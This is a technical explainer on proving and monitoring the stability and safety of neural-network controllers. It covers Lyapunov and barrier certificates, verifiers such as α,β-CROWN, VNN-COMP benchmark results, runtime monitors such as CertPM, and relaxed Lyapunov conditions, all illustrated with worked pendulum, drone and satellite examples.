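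A *satisfiability solver* looks for a state that breaks the claim, here an x in the ring with |x + π(x)| ≥ |x|. Each ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once the solver has fixed this choice for every neuron, only linear inequalities remain. The two neurons cannot both be on, since x and −x are never both positive. The solver records this conflict and skips every later combination that contains it. With only the first neuron on, the next position is ½x, so a counterexample would need ½x ≥ x with x > 0.1, which is impossible. The opposite case fails in the same way, which completes the proof. However, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons, or about 10¹⁵ for 50. Related solvers also accept smooth nonlinear equations, but only up to a numerical tolerance, which enlarges the hole at the centre of the ring.

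*Mixed-integer programming* turns the same choice into a variable a that is 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

force its output y to equal max(0, z). An optimiser then looks for the largest possible value of V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) in the ring. If even the largest value is negative, the claim holds. To avoid trying every combination, the optimiser first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick upper bound, and fixes variables to 0 or 1 only if that bound is not yet negative. The method needs dynamics that are linear or consist of linear pieces.

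*Bound propagation* computes limits on the network's output for a whole set of states at once. If x lies between 0.1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and −0.05, and the next position between −0.4 and 0.95. The next V is then at most 0.95 and the current V at least 0.1, so V could rise by at most 0.85 according to these bounds, although it actually always falls by at least 0.05. The bound is loose because it combines the highest next position with the lowest current one, and no single x produces both.

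*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the set and trying again on each part. If the current position is between 0.775 and 1, the next position is at most 0.6125, which is below 0.775, so this part passes. Halving the parts that fail eventually gives nine parts that all pass, which proves the claim for all positive x in the ring. A part that touches the goal would never pass, however short, because the lowest current V in it is zero.

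Tighter bounds reduce the splitting needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. For positive x, it would keep the next position as ½x and the change in V as −½x, and so prove the claim in one step. Where a neuron's input can have either sign, it encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines and adjusts them to tighten the final bound. Splitting still takes a lot of computation when the state has many components, because the number of parts grows as steeply as the number of points in a grid.

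### Exact certification, region by region

Hyperlyve avoids part of this work because V is a ReLU network, which divides the state space into regions with flat sides. Within each region, V(x) = w·x + b, where w and b are constant. Such a function takes its lowest value at a corner, so V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at every corner. In continuous time, with dx/dt = F(x), the rate of change within a region is dV/dt = w·F(x), and only F still needs branch and bound. Hyperlyve can therefore shrink the hole to states whose components are all below 10⁻⁶ in size. Yarbrough and colleagues put the holes of two competing programs at about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻².

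One of their test cases is the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

which converges from every starting state, although no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. An early candidate with eight neurons divided a box reaching from −10 to 10 on both axes into 16 regions and failed in ten of them. With two layers of eight neurons, the loop found a V that passed in all 73 of its regions, in 8.3 seconds on average.

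The certification is exact in that it uses the true smooth equations rather than a piecewise-linear approximation. The guarantee that it always reaches a result assumes unlimited splitting. The number of regions can also become very large. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, a common size in reinforcement learning, the program took almost 16 minutes just to list 6.4 million regions.

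### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Yarbrough and colleagues tested the whole loop on several systems with a limit of one hour per run. The times are averages over the runs that finished:

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Regions of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 37 | 11 s |
| Lorenz system, non-chaotic | 3 | no | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | yes | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
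| Epidemic in a network | 10 | no | 107 | 77 s |

The epidemic model has the most state variables, but the arm took about 40 times as long. The arm's equations are more complicated and include a controller with four layers of 64 neurons, which the program has to bound together with the mechanics. The box covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the goal. Of the three competing programs, two timed out on the arm and one ended with an error. The researchers were testing their own tool, and the competing programs partly solve a different problem.

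More independent evidence comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run all verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a Lyapunov benchmark for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, whose state has six components. It has 80 tasks, each asking for a proof or a counterexample on a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with less than half a minute per task on average. The controller and V are the same in all of them. Of 13 verifiers, four returned correct answers:

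| Verifier | Rings proved | Rings refuted | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 12.8–16.0 s |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 9.4–11.6 s |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | – |

Refuting a claim took much less computation than proving one. α,β-CROWN found each of its counterexamples in about 0.3 seconds, and two programs that proved none of the claims still refuted most of the false ones. A certificate must name its region because the same V passes on some rings and fails on others, as the split between 68 and 12 shows.

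The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed this benchmark, which may have helped its program, but Vibecheck's result was equally complete, so the tasks do not require that program. A year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the same team claimed to have more than halved the running time on Lyapunov problems. The improvement comes from discarding parts of the search region where no violation can occur.

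A second benchmark in the 2026 competition tests safety certificates that resemble barrier functions, for systems with two to six state variables. The verifier must show that the certified set contains no unsafe state and that the system cannot leave that set. Three programs solved all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six.

The network in the drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, while the spacecraft-docking controller of Arora and colleagues has 75,273. Network size is not the main obstacle to proof, since α,β-CROWN proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters in the same competition as the drone benchmark. Those properties concern small changes to individual images, whereas a Lyapunov claim covers every state in a region.

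Verifiers can contain errors. Across the 3,373 tasks of the main track, Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from a verifier called NeuralSAT and none from Vibecheck, whose developers used an AI coding assistant to write it. The absence of recorded errors is limited evidence that a verifier is correct, because the organisers often do not know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

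### What the proof assumes

An offline proof is a theorem about f, π and a region. The theorem stays true, but it may no longer describe the running machine. If V is a Lyapunov function, a true rise in V during operation means that one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. The one-variable example, in which the controller halves the position each cycle, shows what such failures look like.

The proof assumes that the model is correct. Suppose a technician connects the motor backwards, so that the next position is x − u instead of x + u. The controller still outputs −½x, so the position grows by half in every cycle. Smaller errors also matter, because if the true next position can differ from the model's by up to ε, the proved decrease of ½|x| outweighs the error only where |x| > 2ε. The hole therefore has to be at least that large. In the competition's drone benchmark, f is itself a neural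 network trained to imitate the equations of flight. The 68 proofs are about that network, and applying them to a real drone would require a bound on the network's error.

The model also includes assumptions about timing. Hyperlyve's theorem assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If dx/dt = u and the controller sets u = −150x, the function V = x² then keeps falling. But a digital controller that holds each action for 20 milliseconds changes x to x − 150 · 0.02 · x = −2x, which doubles the distance from the goal in every cycle.

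The proof assumes that the controller receives the true state. If the position sensor reads 0.2 too high, the controller acts on x + 0.2. From a true position of 0.8, the readings fall towards zero (1, 0.5, 0.25, ...), as the theorem predicts. The true distance from the goal falls to 0.05, then rises again and approaches 0.2. A monitor that uses the same sensor would raise no alarm. An engineer can allow for such errors by proving the claim for every sensor error up to 0.2, but the proof then succeeds only for |x| > 0.2.

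*The controller is frozen.* If training continues after the proof and changes the factor in the controller from ½ to 2.5, each cycle turns x into −1.5x. The old proof does not apply to the new controller, so every update needs a new one. At the speeds seen in the competition, proving the claim for one ring takes at least nine seconds, or about 470 control cycles of 20 milliseconds.

*The system starts inside the region.* Convergence is guaranteed only from states in a sublevel set of V that lies wholly inside the box the verifier searched, and this set can be much smaller than the box. Hyperlyve certified the two-variable system above on a box from −10 to 10. From the state (5, 5), x₁ grows to about 55 before it decays. V falls while the state is in the box, but the certificate does not cover states outside it. The guarantee also no longer applies if a gust or a collision pushes the system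 out of the sublevel set.

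## How is the condition checked while the controller runs?

Online checking can work when an offline proof is infeasible or one of its assumptions is in doubt. The monitor can check the condition after the controller's action has taken effect, just before the action, or several seconds earlier, in which case it checks every state the system could reach in that time. Earlier warnings require more computation and more knowledge of the system.

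### Looking back over one cycle

The simple pendulum monitor compares V at the last two measurements. If the certificate's condition is V(xₖ₊₁) < V(xₖ), this comparison tests exactly that condition at xₖ. In continuous time, however, the condition concerns the rate dV/dt at every instant, which no sensor reports. Yu and colleagues estimate the rate with the *difference quotient*

[V(xₙ₊₁) − V(xₙ)] / Δt,

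where Δt is the time between measurements. The quotient is the average rate over the interval. It differs from the rate at the start of the interval by at most

½ Δt · (G·L_F + M·L_G) · M.

Here M is the state's highest speed, G is the steepest slope of V, and L_F and L_G are the *Lipschitz constants* of the equations of motion F and the gradient ∇V. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The bound follows from dV/dt = ∇V·F. In one second the state moves a distance of at most M, so F changes by at most L_F·M and ∇V by at most L_G·M. Therefore dV/dt changes by at most (G·L_F + M·L_G)·M per second, and averaging over the interval gives the factor ½Δt.

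The error in the quotient shrinks in proportion to the time step. For the 1-kilogram pendulum released at 60 degrees with the motor off, the rate changes by at most about 3 watts per second. The quotient is therefore off by at most 0.03 watts with a 20-millisecond cycle and 0.003 watts with a 2-millisecond cycle. Sensor noise limits this improvement, because dividing by a shorter time magnifies the noise.

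The bound also requires that the slope of V never jumps. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the certificate's rate of change is Lipschitz continuous. A ReLU network breaks this assumption wherever two of its linear regions meet.

If V is smooth and the sensors are exact, a quotient of zero or more means that dV/dt was zero or more at some moment between the two measurements, so every alarm reflects a real breach of the strict condition. The monitor can still miss a breach, because V can rise and fall again within one interval.

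Yu and colleagues build this test into their *certificate policy monitor*, CertPM. For a Lyapunov function, CertPM raises an alarm when the quotient is zero or positive away from the goal, when V is negative, or when V is not zero at the goal. For a barrier function, it tests the corresponding conditions and also reports any entry into an unsafe state. These tests suit a system without randomness, where a single transition can show a violation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that in a random system, V can rise by chance in one cycle even though its expected value falls.

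The alarm comes one cycle late, which matters more the further V can rise in that time. If the pendulum's motor cannot exceed 2 newton-metres and the weight moves at 3.1 radians per second, V rises by at most about 0.13 joules in 20 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 19.6 joules of the upright position. For a drone flying close to a wall, a delay of one cycle may be too long.

A monitor that compares only the last two values also does not account for earlier rises. If V takes the values 10, 12, 11 and 10.5, the monitor raises an alarm at 12 but passes 11 and 10.5, although both are still above the starting value. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) instead compares the critic's current value with its value at the last state that passed, and can require a fixed drop between the two. Under this rule, 12, 11 and 10.5 all fail. If V starts at 10 and each pass requires a drop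 of 0.5, there can be at most 20 passes, since V cannot go below zero.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar running benchmark, but randomly accepts some of the learned controller's actions even when the critic's value is worse than the benchmark. This keeps small fluctuations in the critic from excluding the controller too early.

### Falling, or staying below a limit

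All of these are *decrease checks*, which test whether V has fallen. An *envelope check* tests whether V is below a limit. It needs only the current measurement, and Giacobbe and colleagues note that a monitor for such a bound never raises a false alarm, even in a random system. The two kinds of check catch different problems first:

| Event | Decrease check | Envelope check |
|---|---|---|
| The controller adds energy while V is far below the limit | Alarm at the next measurement | Alarm only when V passes the limit |
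| V stops falling | Alarm, if the check demands a strict fall | No alarm |
| The system starts above the limit and V falls | No alarm | Alarm at once |

Suppose the pendulum's limit on V is 4.9 joules, and the network starts pushing in the direction of motion when V is 2 joules. If V rises by 0.012 joules per cycle, as in the earlier example, the decrease check raises an alarm after 20 milliseconds, and the envelope check raises one after nearly 5 seconds.

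A combined check can take its thresholds from an offline proof that V decreases wherever c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The monitor can raise an alarm when V reaches c₂, where the proof no longer applies, or when V is above c₁ and has not fallen. It does not check for a decrease below c₁ because the proof does not guarantee one there.

The limit can also shrink over time, so that the monitor allows brief rises in V but detects when V falls too slowly. If a certificate guarantees dV/dt ≤ −αV, then V should stay at or below V(0)e^(−αt). Suppose the limit starts at 10 and shrinks by 10 percent per cycle. The values 10, 8, 6, 7, 5 pass, even though V rises once. The values 10, 9.9, 9.8 fail at the second measurement because the limit is already 9.

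### One step ahead

With a model of the system, the monitor can check an action before the controller applies it. Let μ(x, u) be the model's prediction of the next state and f(x, u) the true next state, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. If V has the Lipschitz constant L_V, an error of e in the state changes V by at most L_V·e, so

V(f(x, u)) ≤ V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·e.

The monitor accepts the action only if

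V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·e < V(x).

An action passes only if the predicted decrease in V exceeds L_V·e, the largest error that the model can introduce into that prediction. So every action that passes actually lowers V.

For the pendulum, L_V is about 8.5 in the region where V is below 4.9 joules, if radians and radians per second are weighted equally. When the pendulum passes the bottom at 2 radians per second with the motor off, V falls by about 0.008 joules in the next cycle, so the check passes only if the model's error is below about 0.001. Near this state, however, V changes by only about 2 joules per unit change in the state, and using this local constant instead of L_V raises the acceptable error to about 0.004.

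With a larger error, the monitor starts to reject harmless actions. At e = 0.01 and the local constant, the margin is 0.02 joules. Coasting fails the check because friction lowers V by less than this margin. Braking with 0.5 newton-metres lowers V by 0.028 joules, so it passes.

Close to the goal, V is smaller than the margin, so no action can pass the online check. With L_V = 8.5 and e = 0.001, this happens when V is below 0.0085 joules, which corresponds to a swing of about 2.4 degrees. An envelope check can cover this gap, which an offline proof also has.

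*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) computes the margin e from a statistical model that gives a prediction μ(x, u) and its uncertainty σ(x, u). With high probability, the true next value of V lies within L_V·β·σ(x, u) of V(μ(x, u)), where β sets the confidence level. The margin is wide where data are scarce and narrows as the system collects more. In the paper's simulation, a neural-network controller learned to balance an inverted pendulum without ever letting it fall.

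Berkenkamp and colleagues use this bound to certify whole sublevel sets by testing a grid of states. To cover the states between grid points, they add a second margin of (L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V) times the largest distance to a tested state, where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. If all three constants are 1 and no state is more than 0.01 from a tested one, V must fall by an extra 0.03. A monitor that tests only the current state doesn't need this margin.

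Other methods set the margin differently. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the model error, but assumes that the error grows in proportion to the size of the state. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) computes the margin from a running average of recent prediction errors. This requires no error bound in advance, but the margin widens only after predictions worsen, so the check can miss a sudden change in the system.

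A learned value function can replace both the model and V. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) estimates how safe the system will be after a proposed action and builds on a rule that switches to a safe controller if the estimate is below a threshold. The method measures the error in each estimate from the next observation and uses these errors to allow for uncertainty in later decisions. It checks safety rather than convergence, but the same approach could check whether a critic's value falls.

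### Verifying a region ahead

One cycle of warning is too short for a system that needs several seconds to stop, so Henzinger and colleagues check the certificate on every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon. An *abstraction function* uses the measurements so far to compute a region that is certain to contain the system's upcoming path. A verifier then tests the certificate's condition throughout that region.

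The region can be large because it is computed without predicting what the controller will do. For example, suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and can speed up or brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds, its position is uncertain by only 2.5 centimetres either way. After 2 seconds, it can be anywhere from 10 to 30 metres ahead of where it started. This calculation needs a model of the car and the limits on its acceleration, but no access to the controller.

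Access to the controller makes the region of possible next states smaller. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to pass a set of states through the controller network and the dynamics together, using the same kind of bound propagation as offline proofs. This gives a box that contains every possible next state, and repeating the step gives a tube around the system's future path.

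*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a fast way to allow for disturbances. One simulation, with twice as many variables as the system, tracks the lower and upper edges of a box of states. For the system dx/dt = −x + w, with w anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower edge follows the equation with w = −0.1 and the upper edge with w = 0.1. If one variable's rate of change decreases as another variable increases, its lower edge is calculated from the other variable's upper edge. The system cannot leave the box when neither edge moves outwards. In this example, the box from −0.1 to 0.1 meets that condition because both edges stay still.

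Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor is *sound*, meaning that if it gives a positive verdict at time t, the actual path satisfies the certificate's condition up to time t + h, where h is the warning time the system needs, for instance to brake. The theorem requires a region that contains the path, a correct verifier, and fast enough computation. If measurements arrive every Δt seconds, each computation must cover the next 2Δt + h seconds and finish in less than Δt.

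Each computation must look 2Δt further ahead than h because one Δt passes while it runs, and its result must then remain valid for another Δt, until the next result is ready. At that moment the system still needs h seconds of warning. With measurements every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 5 seconds, each computation must look 5.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. If a computation takes longer, the monitor can run several in parallel and look correspondingly further ahead.

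A negative verdict is weaker than a positive one because it shows that the condition fails somewhere in the region, but the system may never reach that point. The monitor nevertheless keeps a negative verdict for the rest of the run.

### A satellite approaching another

The main experiments by Henzinger and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues use barrier functions, not Lyapunov functions, though Henzinger and colleagues expect their method to work for Lyapunov functions too. They test it on a simulated satellite that must stay inside a safe corridor while it approaches another satellite. The state has three position and three velocity components, and the control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. The barrier functions are ReLU networks of four sizes.

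The monitor first expands its region step by step, using the limits on the satellite's thrust. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor returns a positive verdict and stops. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero. That point lies in one of the network's linear regions, where the condition is easy to test. The monitor then works outwards through neighbouring linear regions, and each step switches one neuron on or off.

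The researchers ran the monitor on 323 simulated paths from random starting states and also tried to verify each barrier function offline:

| Layers × neurons per layer | Offline result | Offline time | Online time per step, looking 20 s ahead | Paths with a breach, looking 4 s ahead | Paths with a breach, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid | 50 s | 4.1 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | valid | 253 s | 8.2 ms | 0 | 0 |
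| 8 × 16 | none after 2 hours | – | 4.0–7.8 ms | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | invalid | 6 s | 4.4–8.9 ms | 5 | 181 |

The online times are averages, and where the table gives a range, the higher number is for paths with a breach. The monitor was most useful for the eight-layer network, because it found breaches in milliseconds, whereas the offline verifier had reached no result in two hours. For the largest network, the offline verifier found a counterexample in six seconds, which showed that the certificate was invalid without flying the satellite.

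Offline proof can also use less computing time in the long run. At 4.1 milliseconds per step and ten steps per second, the monitor for the smallest network uses as much computing time in 21 minutes as the complete proof took. The proof needs no further computation as long as its assumptions hold.

The count rose from 5 to 181 paths because the horizon was longer, since the barrier function and the starting states were the same. A longer horizon makes the reachable region larger, so it contains more states where the certificate fails, including many that the satellite would never visit. The counts therefore measure how often the monitor finds reachable states where the certificate fails, not how often the satellite was in danger.

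Average computation times in the experiments were at most 16 milliseconds, well below the 100 milliseconds available. But the soundness theorem requires every computation to finish in time, which cannot be inferred from an average. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the work increases near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has many linear regions to test. The timing is therefore least certain where a late verdict would do the most harm. If the system is already very close to the edge, even a prompt alarm may leave the fallback controller too little time.

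### One path against a grid

Online checking saves the most computation when the monitor tests only the states along the system's path. If the quantity in the certificate's condition has Lipschitz constant L and the check may be off by at most c, test points can be c/L apart, because the quantity changes by at most c over that distance. When each of d state variables ranges from 0 to 1, a grid over all states needs about (L/c)^d points, while a path of length 1 needs about L/c.

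The earlier comparison of a trillion grid points with 100 path points is for L/c = 100 and six variables, as for the satellite. At one microsecond per point, checking the grid takes more than 11 days and checking the path takes 0.1 milliseconds. Measured times for path checks are also short. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.43 milliseconds per step to evaluate a barrier function and update a statistical test while a vision-language-action model controlled a robot.

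Checking a region keeps only part of this saving. In six dimensions, a region that covers a tenth of each axis still contains 10⁶ grid points. This number still grows exponentially with the number of variables, though with a smaller base, so Henzinger and colleagues test whole linear regions instead of points.

In the satellite runs, the largest barrier function was invalid, yet 318 of the 323 paths passed when the monitor looked 4 seconds ahead. Those results held only for the regions the monitor had tested and gave no assurance about the next starting state.

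### Retraining on the alarms

When a state breaches the certificate, the controller, the certificate or both need improvement, so Yu and colleagues collect such states and use them to retrain both networks. Besides CertPM, they use a *predictive policy monitor*, PredPM, which estimates how soon the system could enter an unsafe state or violate one of the barrier function's conditions. PredPM searches within a physical limit for the acceleration that would cause either event soonest, and warns when the estimated time is too short. PredPM resembles the lookahead region but lacks its guarantee, because the search may miss the fastest route.

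The main test involved a simulated delivery drone in a city with 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. The monitors watched 1,000 flights, with 1,200 measurements per flight at intervals of 0.1 seconds. The barrier function B had to satisfy dB/dt + B ≥ 0, which Yu and colleagues call the *non-decreasing condition* even though it lets B fall slowly. For comparison, they also retrained a controller only on unsafe states that the drone had actually entered. The table gives averages over 50 further flights:

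| Source of new training states | Violations found | Time safe | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time meeting the non-decreasing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, fewest warnings | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| PredPM, most warnings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

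Before retraining, the drone was unsafe 6 percent of the time. An envelope check on B would have raised an alarm 13 percent of the time, and a check of the non-decreasing condition would have done so 55 percent of the time. Retraining with CertPM reduced the unsafe time to 0.87 percent, while retraining on unsafe states alone reduced it only to 3.39 percent, despite using more states. Using the certificate to select training states therefore seems to yield more useful ones, including some where the drone is not yet unsafe. CertPM and the two versions of PredPM differ too little to be ranked on safety.

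The monitors in this test only collected data during flights, so the improvement shows that the alarms help with training, not that they can prevent a collision in progress. The method also does not guarantee that retraining will help. Yu and colleagues never saw retraining make a controller worse, but they recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90 percent of the time.

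In a second test, a controller that was already safe almost all the time steered a simulated ship among 32 others. Yu and colleagues left the controller unchanged and retrained only the barrier function, first after 15,000 monitored runs and again after another 20,000. The retrained function violated its conditions much less often. This suggests that many of the original alarms came from flaws in the barrier function rather than unsafe steering.

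*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes repairs during operation. When a new obstacle appears, the method changes the barrier function only near that obstacle. If this is not enough, it also adjusts the controller, and it retrains locally as a last resort.

The evidence for Lyapunov functions is more limited and comes from the appendix of Yu and colleagues' paper. They trained a Lyapunov candidate, V, for the drone and ran CertPM on 25,000 flights, which yielded 3,000 violations for retraining. After retraining, V decreased 91.32 percent of the time, up from 83.13 percent. In another experiment, they retrained a published controller with both a barrier function and a Lyapunov candidate. The drone was then safer and reached its destination in fewer steps on average.

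Even after retraining, V failed to decrease almost 9 percent of the time. In a two-minute flight with ten measurements per second, that rate would trigger about 100 alarms.

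## Does a rise mean failure, and does a fall mean safety?

Frequent alarms like the retrained drone's could come from a flaw in the controller or in V. To separate these two causes, suppose that the monitor measures the state exactly and the system has no random disturbances, so every alarm marks a true rise in V.

### Stable systems whose V rises

Lyapunov's conditions are sufficient for stability, but a stable system can violate them for a particular V, as the matrix example did with the squared norm. A rise in V therefore proves only that this V is not a Lyapunov function for the running system. If someone had proved that it was one, an assumption of the proof has failed. If V was only a candidate, the problem may be the choice of V rather than the system.

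*Converse theorems* start from stability and infer that a Lyapunov function exists. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces their history. Lyapunov proved the first one, for linear systems. José Luis Massera later proved the first for asymptotic stability in nonlinear systems, and by the end of the 1950s mathematicians had settled most cases for ordinary differential equations. Massera's function adds up future distances from the goal. In discrete time, the same idea gives

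V(x₀) = α(‖x₀‖) + α(‖x₁‖) + α(‖x₂‖) + …,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. V falls in each cycle because the first term drops out of the sum. With α(s) = s², this is the quadratic function from the matrix example. Some nonlinear systems converge too slowly for squares. If xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/√(1 + xₖ²) and x₀ = 1, the squared distances are 1, ½, ⅓, …, and their sum is infinite. Their fourth powers add up to about 1.64, so α(s) = s⁴ works.

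To compute this sum, an engineer needs to know the system's whole future from every state, and so must already know whether the system is stable. The theorem guarantees that some Lyapunov function exists, but the engineer's candidate may be a different function. *Necessary and Sufficient Structural Conditions for the Validity of Lyapunov-Type Exponential Stability* (2026) makes a similar point about a published stability criterion. The proof that the criterion is necessary produces some Lyapunov function with suitable growth bounds, but does not show whether a function exists that satisfies bounds fixed in advance.

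A more flexible formula for V does not always help. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes a stable system that has x⁴ + y⁴ as a Lyapunov function but has no polynomial Lyapunov function whose terms all have degree 6. Kellett notes that a system that is stable without converging may have no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone, even when its equations do not change with time.

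### Comparing values several cycles apart

If V rises only briefly, the monitor can compare values further apart in time. The simplest rule raises an alarm if V(xₖ₊M) ≥ V(xₖ) for some fixed number of cycles M. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) proves a related result for continuous-time systems that meet a convergence condition. For each function that grows without limit with the distance from the goal, there is a fixed time after which its value is lower, whatever the starting state. In the matrix example, M = 35 works for the squared norm, because from any state it is at least 5 percent lower 35 cycles later. With a 20-millisecond cycle, however, the monitor must wait 0.7 seconds to check a state, instead of 0.02.

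Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, give two conditions that let V rise locally as long as it falls on average every few steps. The more general of the two is convex, so a semidefinite program can search for V. In full, the relaxed condition that Long and colleagues use is

(1/M) · [σ₁V(xₖ₊₁) + … + σ_M V(xₖ₊M)] < V(xₖ),

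where the weights σᵢ are nonnegative, average at least 1, and may depend on the state xₖ. If none of the next M values were below V(xₖ), the weighted average could not be below it either. So at least one of them is lower, and repeating the argument from there gives a falling sequence of values at most M cycles apart.

Suppose M = 2 and the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, which Long and colleagues chose for an inverted pendulum. If V takes the values 10, 12 and 7, the weighted average of the last two is 8, so the state with V = 10 passes. If the values are 10, 12 and 11, the average is 11.2 and the monitor raises an alarm, one cycle later than the simple monitor, which would have raised it at 12. The monitor can raise the alarm immediately if V jumps from 10 to 50 or more, because the first term alone is then at least 10 and no later value can bring the average below that.

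The rule therefore allows the Lyapunov function to rise almost fivefold in one cycle, and the system can leave a sublevel set before it returns. Long and colleagues show that trajectories that start in the certified set still converge, but the set is no longer invariant. An envelope check at the set's edge could raise an alarm during normal operation, and the system could hit an obstacle just outside the set.

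What the designer gains is a larger certified region. Long and colleagues trained controllers together with V for three systems and proved the condition with α,β-CROWN. The volumes are comparable only within a row:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

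The region doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10 percent for the other two. Each column has its own trained controller, so the looser condition may not account for all of the gain. Proofs took longer with larger M because the verifier has to bound several future states at once.

For controllers already trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers used longer windows and tested the condition on sampled states instead of proving it. In one task, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it first had to swing the pendulum back and forth. With M = 15, the condition held in all 10,000 test states. On a similar task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it held in all 1,000,000 test states with M = 20. If the test states were independent random draws, the pendulum result shows with 99 percent confidence that the condition fails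 in fewer than 0.05 percent of states. Both tests left out a small region around the goal.

The paper's general stability proof has a gap because it relies on the premise that a lower V means a smaller distance from the goal. In the matrix example, V falls while the distance grows. Using sublevel sets instead of distances closes the gap if those sets are bounded.

It is often possible to construct an ordinary Lyapunov function from such a relaxed one. Ahmadi and Parrilo show how to do this under their conditions, though the resulting formula is more complicated. With fixed weights of 0.4 and 1.6, W(xₖ) = V(xₖ) + 0.8V(xₖ₊₁) is such a function. For the values 10, 12 and 7, W falls from 19.6 to 17.6. Long and colleagues propose V(xₖ) + βV(xₖ₊₁) with β below 0.2, but for β = 0.1 this function rises from 11.2 to 12.7 on the same values, so their construction does not work in general. Tracking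 W doesn't speed up the monitor, because W depends on the next state.

### Candidates that fail in small regions

Some candidate Lyapunov functions V fall almost everywhere but rise in a few small regions. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, study them in continuous time on a ring c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. They call a state bad if V does not fall faster than the rate aV there (dV/dt ≥ −aV). Their theorem requires that each connected bad region be small enough, that V never rise at a rate of ac₁ or more, and that the ring contain no equilibrium. If the system starts far enough inside the outer edge, V then ends up at most slightly above c₁, though it may overshoot a little on the way.

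The proof limits the time the system can spend in a bad region. Because dV/dt changes gradually from state to state, each state where V rises has a ball of bad states around it. As the system moves, a disc of this radius sweeps out a tube, which must fit entirely inside the bad region. A small region can hold only a short tube, and the system gets through it quickly because its speed in the ring has a minimum above zero. An equilibrium inside the region would break this argument because the system could stay there forever.

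In the paper's example, the state spirals towards the origin and V is the squared distance from the origin. Inside a disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.8 from the origin, the equations change so that V falls more slowly and briefly rises near the disc's centre. The disc has an area of 0.00031, which is within the theorem's limit of about 0.00039. The theorem therefore guarantees that V never exceeds an earlier value in the ring by more than 0.0007. This bound is very cautious, because V rises by less than 0.000001 on any pass through the disc.

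While the state is in the ring, a monitor based on this theorem would raise an alarm when V is more than 0.0007 above its lowest value so far. The alarm is delayed by the time V takes to climb this far, so the monitor detects a slow rise late. The engineer also needs to know that the bad regions are small, which Liu and colleagues suggest checking by testing random states. If about 19,000 random states from the ring in their example all pass, the engineer can be 99 percent confident that the total bad area is below the limit.

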